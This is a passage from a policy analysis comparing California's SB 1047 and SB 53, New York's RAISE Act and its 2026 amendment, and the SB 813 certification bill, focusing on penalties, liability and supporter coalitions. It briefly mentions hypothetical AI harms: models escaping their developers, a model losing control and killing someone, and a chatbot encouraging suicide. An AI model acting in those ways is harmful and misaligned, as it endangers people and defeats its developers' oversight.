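The cut still weakens deterrence. In the earlier SB 1047 example, a test for dangerous abilities cost $3 million. Under the July amendments, a developer with one earlier knowing and dangerous violation would have saved money by running the test if it thought the state had more than a 30 percent chance of catching it and collecting $10 million. With a $1 million maximum, skipping the test is cheaper even if the state is certain to find out. A developer that skips the test and then claims to have run it has probably committed two violations, but the maximum penalties would total $2 million, still less than the cost of the test.

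The loss of the audits made violations harder to discover. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that catching a company that broke its own safety rules would now depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The September amendments also narrowed which insiders were protected. The July whistleblower rules covered contractors, including outside specialists hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses. The final version covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. The Chamber's coalition had objected in July to defining contractors as employees, but suggested a different term that would have protected both groups.

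A change to the definition of catastrophic risk drew less attention. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident." The July version had also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct." If criminals used a model to steal $60 million from each of 20 banks, the $1.2 billion total might have qualified under the July version. Under the enacted text, it would qualify only if a court treated the thefts as one incident.

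The second change narrowed the bill's coverage of cyberattacks. In July the bill covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack." The final law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. In the hospital example, a criminal directs the attack, so the case would probably fall outside the definition even if 60 patients died. The Chamber's coalition had objected to both July phrases. It argued that counting a scheme or course of conduct contradicted the words "single incident" and greatly widened the bill. It also argued that existing software can already assist in a cyberattack.

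### A developer that keeps its promises

The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies with models of that size must also publish a basic report and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

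Suppose a large developer spends $500 million on computing power for a new model. In its published framework, the developer promises to test every model for the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon. The new model passes the test, and the developer publishes an accurate summary and releases the model. Eight months later, a man uses the model's expert-level advice to make a pathogen that kills 200 people.

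The deaths meet the law's threshold, so the company must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If more people are in imminent danger, it must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If it makes the required reports on time, it has broken none of the rules above and owes no penalty.

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including testing, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but it sets no standard for any of them. The company would therefore have complied even if its test was poor and competitors had been using a much better one for a year. A company that finds one of its own promises too expensive can also revise the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

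Under the final text of SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the weak test showed a lack of reasonable care. If a court agreed, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of computing power, or $50 million, and the state could also have sought damages.

The victims' families can still sue for negligence under SB 53. The company would point out that it kept all its promises. The families would reply that it should have promised more, and they could quote a finding in the law that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The finding creates no duty, but it suggests that legislators thought a careful developer must do more than publish a plan.

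If the company had skipped the test, the state could collect up to $1 million for the broken promise. The families would receive none of that money, but they could use the violation as evidence of carelessness. Transformer similarly argues that the frameworks in general may help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. SB 53 may therefore make some existing claims easier to prove, even though it creates no new claims for people hurt by AI.

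SB 53 is also stronger than the final SB 1047 in one respect, because the state can penalize a developer for skipping a promised test even if no one has been hurt. It does not have to show that the model was dangerous, although a harmless violation should bring a smaller penalty. Under SB 1047, the state could usually have collected a penalty only after harm or an imminent threat.

SB 53 resembles half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It lets the state enforce published safety plans but does not make a developer share liability when a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic still supported the bill, and in its letter to the Assembly committee it praised the use of disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates" and did not ask for such liability to be added.

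The law does let one group of private individuals sue, namely employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. A court can award legal fees to those who win.

### Why Wiener left liability out

Wiener's press release presents the lack of new liability as a feature of the bill without giving a reason for it. The four usual explanations are the veto, the expert report, industry opposition and the sponsors' strategy. The order of events helps to distinguish them. The bill already lacked liability for harm in early spring, before the experts had finished their work and before business groups had sent any letters of opposition, so its absence was not a concession won in negotiations over SB 53's text.

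Wiener's SB 53 departed from Newsom's veto message in two ways. The governor had objected mainly to choosing models by their cost and computing power, and he had asked for "severe consequences for bad actors." Wiener kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations and reduced the consequences. In July, the Chamber's coalition quoted the veto message against him for keeping the threshold.

Newsom's advisers may have said more in private. According to a CalMatters transcript, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Assembly committee on September 11 that the last amendments came from negotiations with the administration and other stakeholders. Those negotiations help explain why the bill became weaker in September, but not why it had no liability terms in March.

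The experts' report helps explain the July version of SB 53. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published a draft in March and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June. The report recommends public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Transformer wrote that it notably lacked "any serious discussion of legal liability."

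The Assembly committee does quote one passage about liability, according to which companies could benefit from publishing their safety practices and having outsiders check them, "potentially reducing their liability exposure" compared with waiting for lawsuits. On this view, disclosure and good practice help companies avoid liability, which is different from the view that liability makes companies careful.

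Wiener did not treat the report as binding, since he gave up the audits even though it argued at length for independent evaluation. But his opponents used it as a standard. The Chamber's coalition complained wherever it thought SB 53 departed from the report, and a new liability clause would have been an obvious target. This would have discouraged Wiener from adding one in July, whatever his reasons for leaving it out earlier.

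Industry opposition is a more likely reason for the original choice. Opponents of SB 1047 had complained loudly about liability, and Wiener had thought it was their real objection. In July 2025 the Chamber's coalition wrote that, compared with SB 1047, it appreciated the new bill's effort "to focus on transparency and liability." The wording is confusing, but the coalition was probably thanking Wiener for moving away from liability. It also asked that the original developer not be liable for changes other companies make to its model.

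Removing liability did not satisfy the trade associations. They had not opposed the whistleblower bill in April, but several opposed it once it required safety plans and reports. Transformer reported that their complaints had moved from liability to paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," said Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel.

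But the opposition was quieter than in 2024. The Chamber formally asked for amendments instead of the bill's defeat. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair asked why the large AI companies had not taken positions, and Wiener said he could not speak for them. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, but it asked him to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements in place of the state's rules.

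The votes in the legislature changed less than one might expect. The table shows the final vote in each house.

| Final vote | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 48–16 | 45–7 |
| Senate | 29–9 | 29–8 |

The 2025 Assembly figures come from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which recorded them before the official roll call was available, and the Senate figures come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 53 had fewer opponents in the Assembly than SB 1047 but did not win more votes in favor in either house. Wiener already had enough support in the legislature in 2024 but had failed to persuade Newsom, so any advantage he gained by omitting liability was probably with the governor.

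The sponsors described the bill in similarly modest terms. The Secure AI Project, a new sponsor that year, called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in the July letter it sent with other groups. Its co-founder Thomas Woodside said in a press release from Encode AI (2025) that SB 53 would provide "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure." Sneha Revanur of Encode, who had praised SB 1047 a year earlier for building on tort law, called SB 53 "a common-sense consensus." Wiener told the September hearing that the bill was "very light touch."

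Economic Security California Action still had its own priority, CalCompute. Its director, Teri Olle, discussed it in her September testimony, saying that Stanford had about 300 of the specialized chips needed for large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. When Newsom signed the bill, her statement in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) was again mostly about public computing and mentioned "common-sense transparency and safety standards" more briefly. The group had already lost SB 1047's rules on computing prices, so CalCompute was the main thing it could still win.

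None of these statements explains why the sponsors did not ask for liability. Most plausibly, Wiener and his allies started without it because it was the most heavily attacked part of SB 1047 and they needed the same governor's signature, and then had little reason to add it. The timing and their emphasis on modesty are consistent with this account but do not prove it.

### Who supported a bill without liability

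The coalition's listed size barely changed. The Assembly privacy committee's list for SB 1047 in June 2024 had 39 names, and its list for SB 53 in July 2025 had 40, three of which were versions of Encode's name. The mix of organizations changed more. The table compares selected groups from the two lists.

| Type of group | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice | Encode, Secure AI Project, Redwood Research |
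| Labor | SEIU California | SEIU California, Iron Workers district council |
| Children and families | – | Common Sense Media, Children's Advocacy Institute |
| Technology and economic fairness | Economic Security California Action | Economic Security California Action, TechEquity Action, Tech Oversight California |
| Privacy | Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, both "support if amended" | Oakland Privacy |
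| Latino community | Latino Community Foundation | – |

Some of the groups that appear new in 2025 had supported SB 1047 at other times. TechEquity spoke for it at a July 2024 hearing, and the Iron Workers were on the April 2024 list. The Children's Advocacy Institute is more clearly new, since it had taken no recorded position on SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Watchdog, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the ACLU and the NAACP are missing from the 2025 lists.

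Supporter lists from different stages of SB 53 suggest that dropping liability was not what brought in the children's and consumer groups. In April, when the bill contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 supporters, including no unions and none of the large children's organizations. The number rose to 40 in July, after Wiener had added the transparency rules, and to 56 in September. The bill contained no liability for harm at any of these dates, so the absence of liability cannot by itself explain why so many groups joined later.

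The new transparency rules are one likely cause of the increase in support by July. They gave groups that distrusted technology companies something to support besides the protection of a few employees. But more organizations usually write letters as a bill nears the governor, as they did for SB 1047, so some of the July supporters may have liked the bill all along.

The bill's text is less likely to explain the growth between July and September, because the bill was getting weaker. At least six of the 16 new names belong to organizations of parents or young people, including Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Young People's Alliance. Encode had spent part of that year organizing against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and said its open letters on the subject represented more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. It could ask the same people to support SB 53. In September,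 Billen told legislators that AI seemed to be following the path of unregulated social media.

These groups supported a bill that did little about the harms they knew best. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had encouraged children to kill themselves, then conceded that such a case "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill." A single suicide would fall far short of the threshold of more than 50 people. Parents' groups might still have valued the precedent, or the chance to make AI companies answer to the state at all.

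Oakland Privacy's move from conditional to full support also has several possible causes. It already backed SB 53 in April, when the bill kept little of SB 1047 beyond whistleblower protection and CalCompute. One of the omitted provisions would have required cloud companies to collect identifying details from large customers. A privacy group had a more obvious reason to dislike that requirement than to dislike developer liability.

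Other supporters had asked for more liability elsewhere. The September list included the Future of Life Institute, which had recommended strict liability to the European Commission, as well as TechEquity Action and the California Federation of Labor Unions, which had both fought for workers' and consumers' rights to sue. The committee's 2025 lists have no "support if amended" heading, although it had used one for SB 1047, so it would probably have recorded any group that made its support conditional on new liability.

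Some supporters may still have wanted liability. The analyses print only a few letters, so a group could have asked for it in an unprinted letter that otherwise supported the bill. A group could also have left the request out because it thought it had no chance.

SB 53's supporters seem to have been willing to accept a bill without new liability as long as it preserved existing claims. TechEquity, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy had jointly opposed a version of another 2025 bill, SB 813, that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. All three supported SB 53, which gave injured people no new claim but left their existing ones intact.

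## The RAISE Act in New York, 2025 and 2026

New York's frontier AI bill started out similar to SB 1047 and ended up similar to SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced an identical Senate bill later that month. The legislature passed a shorter version on June 12. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after legislative leaders had agreed to replace most of it.

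A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. Governors therefore often sign in return for a chapter amendment, a second bill that makes the changes they want. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act's amendment on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original, stricter version had an effective date of March 19, 2026, according to another law firm, Alston & Bird, so it was nominally in force for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment.

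No version of the RAISE Act gave people injured by a model a new claim for damages. The two rounds of changes, one before the June vote and one in the deal with Hochul, concerned what the state could punish and how heavily.

| Term | March 2025 bill | Text passed in June and signed in December 2025 | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage | Same | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
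| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Maximum civil penalty | 5 percent of the developer's total computing costs for frontier models, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders sought by the attorney general | Allowed | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Private right of action for injured people | None (text silent) | Expressly none | Expressly none |
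| Contracts that shift liability for a violation to users | Void | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Corporate structures designed to avoid liability | Affiliated companies could have to pay | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Savings clause | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The March bill

Bores's original text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. These developers had to publish a safety protocol, put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and hold back any model whose release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes the bill as inspired by SB 1047, and the two bills have very similar enforcement sections.

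Bores tied the maximum penalty to a developer's total spending on computing power for its frontier models, whereas SB 1047 had tied penalties to the cost of a single model. Under his approach, the maximum rose each time a company trained another frontier model. A company that had spent $2 billion in total could owe up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

Two clauses modeled on SB 1047 would have made these penalties harder to avoid. One voided contracts that shifted liability for breaking the act to users, and the other covered corporate structures designed to avoid liability. The second clause refers to recovering "damages," although nothing else in the New York bill allowed the attorney general to seek them. The word probably comes from SB 1047, whose final version did allow California's attorney general to seek damages.

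Employees were the only private individuals who could have received money. If a company retaliated against someone for reporting a serious danger, the attorney general could recover up to $10,000 for that person, and the person could also ask a court for an injunction. The protection also covered contractors, corporate officers, and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, and it applied even if the company had broken no law.

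The bill also required an annual outside audit, with a redacted report for the public. On May 20, in *The RAISE Act* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores stressed the importance of third-party audits and whistleblower protections. The legislature passed his bill within a month, without either provision.

### Cuts before the June vote

The text that passed, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as amended in June, also lacks the clauses on contracts and corporate structures. A commenter on thezvi's *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of the bill, wrote that whistleblower protections in a June 3 version were missing from a June 9 version. New York's general labor law still protected workers who reported a substantial danger to public safety, but the bill no longer had special whistleblower terms for AI companies.

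Some later accounts of the bill describe requirements it no longer contained. American Innovators Network warned in *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page asking Hochul for a veto, that compliance could require "external review." The June text required developers to review their own protocols each year but did not require them to hire outside reviewers.

Fixed penalties replaced the percentages. The old and new maximums were equal for a developer that had spent $200 million on computing power, since 5 percent of that is $10 million and 15 percent is $30 million. For a developer that had spent $120 million, the maximum for a first violation rose from $6 million to $10 million, while for the company that had spent $2 billion, it fell from $100 million to $10 million. The change therefore mostly helped the richest developers, and the benefit would have grown as they trained larger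 models.

The legislature also narrowed developers' responsibility for misuse by others. In the March version, harm done by another person counted if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely." In the June version, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

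Suppose a trained biologist uses a model to make a pathogen in a month instead of a year. The model has clearly made the attack easier, which might have been enough under the March version of the bill. Under the June version, the state would also have had to show that such an attack was a probable result of releasing the model and that a practical safeguard would have helped. Both issues are familiar from negligence cases, but they are harder to prove than the time saved.

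Two new sentences dealt with lawsuits. One stated that the act created no private right of action. The March bill had not created one either, but New York courts sometimes infer a right to sue from a statute that does not mention one, and the new sentence ruled that out. The other sentence let a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. Defendants can usually argue this anyway, so it probably changed little.

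The June text still contained two provisions that could have helped injured people in ordinary negligence suits. They could have cited the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model as a statutory duty. The text also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for five years after withdrawing the model. A victim's lawyers could have asked for those records in court, which would have eased the common problem that only the company knows what went wrong.

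### Industry's complaints about liability

On June 3 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, asked Assembly leaders to hold the bill without a vote. In its letter, CCIA (2025) made two objections, both about liability. It said developers would be liable for third parties' actions they could not predict, and like the California Chamber of Commerce, it compared developers to engine makers. It also objected to the clause on contracts, because open-source licenses usually require users to accept responsibility for what they do with the software.

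The first objection overstated the bill, which penalized developers for breaking their own duties, not for everything their users did, although foreseeable misuse by others did affect whether a release was too dangerous. The second objection was also too broad, because the March clause voided only terms covering liability "arising from a violation of this article." A license could still have disclaimed responsibility for an ordinary software fault.

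The version that passed nine days after the letter omits the contract clause. The trade associations may have had some influence, but other groups had also written to legislators in May, and the timing alone does not show who persuaded Bores to drop the clause.

The narrower bill did not satisfy open-source developers. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents developers and researchers who work with open models, wrote on June 10 that the bill made them "liable for scenarios they cannot prevent." It called foreseeability and preventability "untested concepts." Applying them to frontier models is new, but courts have applied them to other dangerous products for decades.

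The AI Alliance had a better point about how the release ban would affect open models. A company that publishes its model's weights can't add a filter or cut off a dangerous user after release, as it could if it ran the model only on its own servers, and other people can remove the safeguards it built in. A court considering what security measure would have prevented an attack might therefore find that the only realistic one was keeping the weights private. For this reason, the group feared "a de facto ban" on large open models. The strength of that objection depends on how dangerous the models are, since the ban applied only to unreasonable risks.

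American Innovators Network made weaker claims about startups. Its veto page said the $100 million threshold counted all the research a company did over its lifetime, so "every startup will eventually be covered." The total did accumulate over time, but it included only the cost of computing power for the final training of frontier models. A model usually had to cost more than $100 million by itself to qualify as a frontier model, though a smaller model trained on a frontier model's output had to cost only $5 million.

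In an earlier page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, American Innovators Network attacked the RAISE Act together with New York's AI Act (the bill on algorithmic discrimination) and a third AI bill. The group complained that all three threatened startups with "major penalties for unclear violations." As in California, supporters of frontier bills and supporters of discrimination bills faced some of the same opponents, whether or not they worked together.

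These arguments had little effect on the vote. By thezvi's count, the Assembly passed the bill 119–22 and the Senate 58–1. Opponents then concentrated on Hochul, who had until the end of the year to decide because the legislature could wait months before formally sending her the bill.

### Parents, bioweapons and social media

The sponsors appealed to both children's safety and the risk of catastrophe, sometimes in the same document. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) asked, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" The same press release also warned of biological attacks and the loss of human control over AI. In July, after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned about biological threats, the sponsors responded in a statement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), that the time to regulate AI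 "to prevent catastrophe is now."

The outside campaign for the RAISE Act involved groups similar to those behind SB 53. Encode, which had co-sponsored both California bills, supported the act. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and ParentsTogether, a parents' organization that had backed SB 1047, also supported it. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published extracts from two letters it helped organize or sign that autumn.

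In the first, a coalition letter of November 17, the signers wrote that the bill would provide "the basic protections that we failed to enact" when social media appeared, and that young people had suffered for more than a decade as a result. In the second, of December 12, more than 150 New York parents told Hochul that some of the world's largest AI companies were lobbying against "even the most basic AI safety requirements."

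In these extracts, the signers base their arguments on children's safety and the behavior of large companies. They do not mention mass casualties, damages or the right to sue. The Tech Oversight Project's own statement praises a movement to hold technology executives "accountable for their products," but the RAISE Act would have done this through safety plans and penalties paid to the state, not through compensation.

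American Innovators Network saw that these arguments did not match the bill, and told Hochul that the law would do little to protect children or consumers. The group was largely right about the text, because harm to a single child would have fallen far short of the bill's threshold. As with SB 53, the parents may have cared more about the precedent.

People who worried mainly about catastrophe also showed little interest in compensation. thezvi, who strongly supported the bill, noted that it had no clause on compensating victims and that its fines did not grow with the damage. He thought that after a real disaster the fines would be "the least of your problems," presumably because a developer would face other lawsuits. He considered the bill too weak, but valued it mostly for making companies publish safety plans that others could criticize.

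In *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?*, Salib called it puzzling that some writers wanted rules on catastrophic risk but opposed the actual bills. His latest example was Kevin Frazier's article against the RAISE Act in the legal publication Lawfare.

The positions of New York's unions, civil-rights organizations and trial lawyers are harder to establish, because New York has no equivalent of California's committee lists. The letters that the Tech Oversight Project quotes do not establish them either. Unions had most to gain from the whistleblower protections, which had been removed before the vote. No version of the bill created a new claim for trial lawyers to bring, but versions before the final amendment would have given them a safety duty and test records to use in existing claims.

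### Hochul's counteroffer

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the autumn negotiations by proposing to replace the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. She treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors could not accept it, and talks seemed stuck for a time. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto the bill unless she got California's text.

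The Tech Oversight Project reports that Bores meanwhile became the first named target of Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee was spending millions of dollars against him. This shows how much some in the industry disliked his work on AI, but not that the spending changed Hochul's position.

The compromise used SB 53 as its base, and the sponsors won several additions. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, write regulations and charge large developers for its costs. It may also consider requiring further reports, so the disclosure rules could expand without another vote in the legislature.

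A smaller change in wording may affect enforcement. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" various risks, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The state can penalize a company for failing to follow its own plan, and a specific promise is easier to enforce than a general one. But the company still decides what to promise, and the threat of a penalty gives a cautious lawyer a reason to include few promises.

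The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the use of spending on computing power to decide which companies to cover. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), instead reserves its main duties and penalties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. City & State points out that some advanced AI companies raise billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenue.

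Both sponsors presented the result as a victory. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country," and Bores said it proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety." Gounardes's claim is reasonable on incident reporting and oversight. But SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, and the New York amendment has no such section. Bores's first bill went further than California on this point.

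Hochul wrote on X that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI and that New York was "setting the national standard." She signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws. Her remarks do not explain why she wanted California's version of the law. Matching the two states' rules would have partly answered industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and the largest developers already had to prepare for SB 53. She may also not have wanted to fight the companies over stricter rules.

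Hochul's amendment removed the release ban and the explicit power to seek court orders, and cut the maximum penalty by 90%. The legislature had already dropped the bill's audits, whistleblower protections and rules against shifting liability by June. The bill had never contained a right to compensation.

### What a violation costs

The next table compares the maximum penalty for a first violation under the text Hochul signed in December and under the amendment. The developer has $2 billion in annual revenue in every row except the last. Both versions tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, so the actual amount could be much lower.

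| Violation | December 2025 text | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skips a safety test promised in its published plan. | $10 million | $1 million |
| It takes five days to report that it lost control of a model, which killed someone. | $10 million | $1 million |
| It does not report that spies stole its model's weights, which makes a catastrophe more likely but has not hurt anyone yet. | $10 million | No penalty |
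| Its tests show that a model is unreasonably dangerous. It publishes the results accurately and releases the model, which its own plan allows. | $10 million | No penalty |
| A developer with $100 million in revenue, which has spent $300 million on training frontier models, skips a promised test. | $10 million | No penalty |

As under SB 53, a developer would now save money by skipping the $3 million safety test in the earlier example, even if the state were certain to collect the maximum penalty for a first violation.

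New York's higher maximum for later violations could change this result. A developer that skips the test and then claims to have run it may have committed two violations. If a court treats the false claim as a "subsequent violation," the two penalties could reach $4 million, more than the cost of the test. In California the same conduct could cost at most $2 million. The difference would matter only to a company that expected the state to discover the lie, which may be difficult without audits or special protection for whistleblowers.

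The amendment also weakened the reporting rule for stolen model weights, which is a less obvious loss. The December text required developers to report a theft within 72 hours if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment, like SB 53, covers a theft only once it has resulted in death or injury. New York set a shorter deadline than California but kept a definition that excludes one of the clearest early warnings. The new office might be able to fill this gap by using its power to require more information.

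The amendment still bars large developers from operating frontier models in New York, but only when they have not filed a statement naming their owners and contacts or paid their share of the office's costs. A missing statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The attorney general may also be able to seek an injunction against repeated violations under New York's general law on illegal business practices, but the RAISE Act itself no longer provides for one.

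The fourth row of the table matters more to injured people than the size of any penalty, because they would not receive the penalty money anyway. If the dangerous model later helped someone kill 200 people, the families could have sued for negligence under the December text, argued that the release broke state law, and asked for the detailed test records that the developer had to keep. Under the amendment, they can still sue, but the release itself would not have broken any rule, and the developer has to keep only the unredacted versions of what it published. The families could quote the finding on "due care" that New York copied from SB 53, but it would be much weaker evidence than a violation of a prohibition.

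## Bills to shield developers from liability, 2025 and 2026

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all preserved injured people's existing claims. In 2025 and 2026, legislators in California and Illinois considered two bills that would have taken some of those claims away. California's SB 813 offered protection from lawsuits to AI products that passed a private safety inspection. Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from suits over the largest disasters if they published and followed a safety plan. California enacted SB 813 in September 2026 without the protection, and SB 3444 never reached a floor vote.

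### Private certifiers

Senator Jerry McNerney, who also wrote the unions' bills on workplace software, introduced SB 813 in February 2025. According to his office, certification under the bill would be voluntary, and developers that met the standards would be eligible for "certain legal protections."

The attorney general would designate one or more private certifiers, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three-year terms. Each applicant had to submit a plan for inspecting AI products that addressed cyberattacks, manipulation, models that act on their own or escape their developers, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are the catastrophic-risk groups' usual concerns, but the bill covered more than frontier models. A certifier could approve almost any program that used AI to do work that normally takes human intelligence.

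The California Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 29. In the version the committee considered, certification was an affirmative defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except a claim of intentional misconduct. The defense, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield," protected the developer, any business that used the product, and the end user. It would probably not have blocked a job applicant's discrimination suit.

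The committee's staff doubted that the state could supervise the certifiers. Each certifier would audit its own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could accept or reject an inspection plan but not change it. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, told the staff that only a handful of bodies, itself included, were likely to have the necessary expertise.

### One crash under four rules

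The committee illustrated the shield with an example about self-driving cars. A developer sells a certified driving system to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety faults but puts the cars on public streets anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The table shows what would happen to the family's claims under ordinary negligence law and three versions of SB 813.

| Rule | Claim against the fleet company | Claim against the developer |
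|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Strong, because the company knew about the faults | Succeeds if the family proves that the developer designed or tested the system carelessly |
| SB 813 in April 2025 | Fails unless the company's misconduct was intentional | Fails unless the developer's misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813 in May 2025 | Same as ordinary negligence | The court presumes that the developer was careful until the family brings contrary evidence |
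| SB 813 as enacted in 2026 | Same as ordinary negligence, though a proper audit counts as relevant evidence | Same as ordinary negligence, though a proper audit counts as relevant evidence |

Under the April version, the family would probably have recovered nothing from the fleet company, the party most clearly at fault, because ignoring a known fault may be reckless but is not intending to hurt someone. The staff thought the defense would also discourage companies from looking for faults in certified products, since a company that knew of no fault could not have intended the harm. In another of their examples, if a certified companion chatbot encouraged a user toward suicide, the user's family would have lost the right to sue that SB 243 was about to create.

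McNerney accepted the committee's amendments, which reduced the protection. Only developers could now benefit from certification, so the fleet company would have faced an ordinary negligence suit. The developer's defense became a rebuttable presumption of due care, which the family could overcome with any admissible evidence that the court found "contrary to the presumption." Emails from the fleet company warning the developer about the faults might have been enough.

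The presumption would have helped developers much less than the defense. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so one with no evidence would lose with or without the presumption. A certificate might still have impressed a jury or lowered a settlement. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warns that the presumption might encourage additional lawsuits, but does not explain why a rule that favored defendants would do so.

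### Safety in exchange for immunity

One argument for a full shield is that ordinary liability gives developers too little reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion in assets declined a $200 million safety measure that would have cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Suppose the developer also expects to pay $100 million in damages for smaller accidents, and a certifier will approve its model only if it adopts the measure. The table compares its choices.

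| Developer's choice | Spending on safety | Expected damages it pays | Total cost to the developer | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $300 million | $300 million | $2.1 billion |
| Adopt the measure without certification | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million | $1.1 billion |
| Adopt the measure and receive the full defense | $200 million | $0 | $200 million | $1.1 billion |
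| Adopt the measure and receive a presumption that cuts expected damages by 10 percent | $200 million | $180 million | $380 million | $1.1 billion |
| Receive the full defense from a lax certifier that asks only for $20 million of useless tests | $20 million | $0 | $20 million | $2.1 billion |

With the full defense and a strict certifier, the developer saves $100 million by adopting a measure it would otherwise reject, and the public's expected losses fall by $1 billion. This comes at the expense of people hurt in smaller accidents, who no longer receive any damages. A group worried mainly about catastrophe might accept this trade, but one that represents injured consumers would have good reason to refuse.

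Victims lose less under the presumption, but it gives the developer too little reason to adopt the measure. The developer's incentive is the damages it no longer has to pay, so the legislature could not protect victims' claims without making certification less attractive.

The last row is the outcome the Judiciary Committee's staff feared most. They expected certifiers that competed for clients to lower their standards. SB 813 offered some protection against this, because the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a product it had approved caused significant harm, and a developer kept its defense only while its product remained certified. But the attorney general would have learned about problems mainly from the certifiers' own reports, and revoking a designation after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

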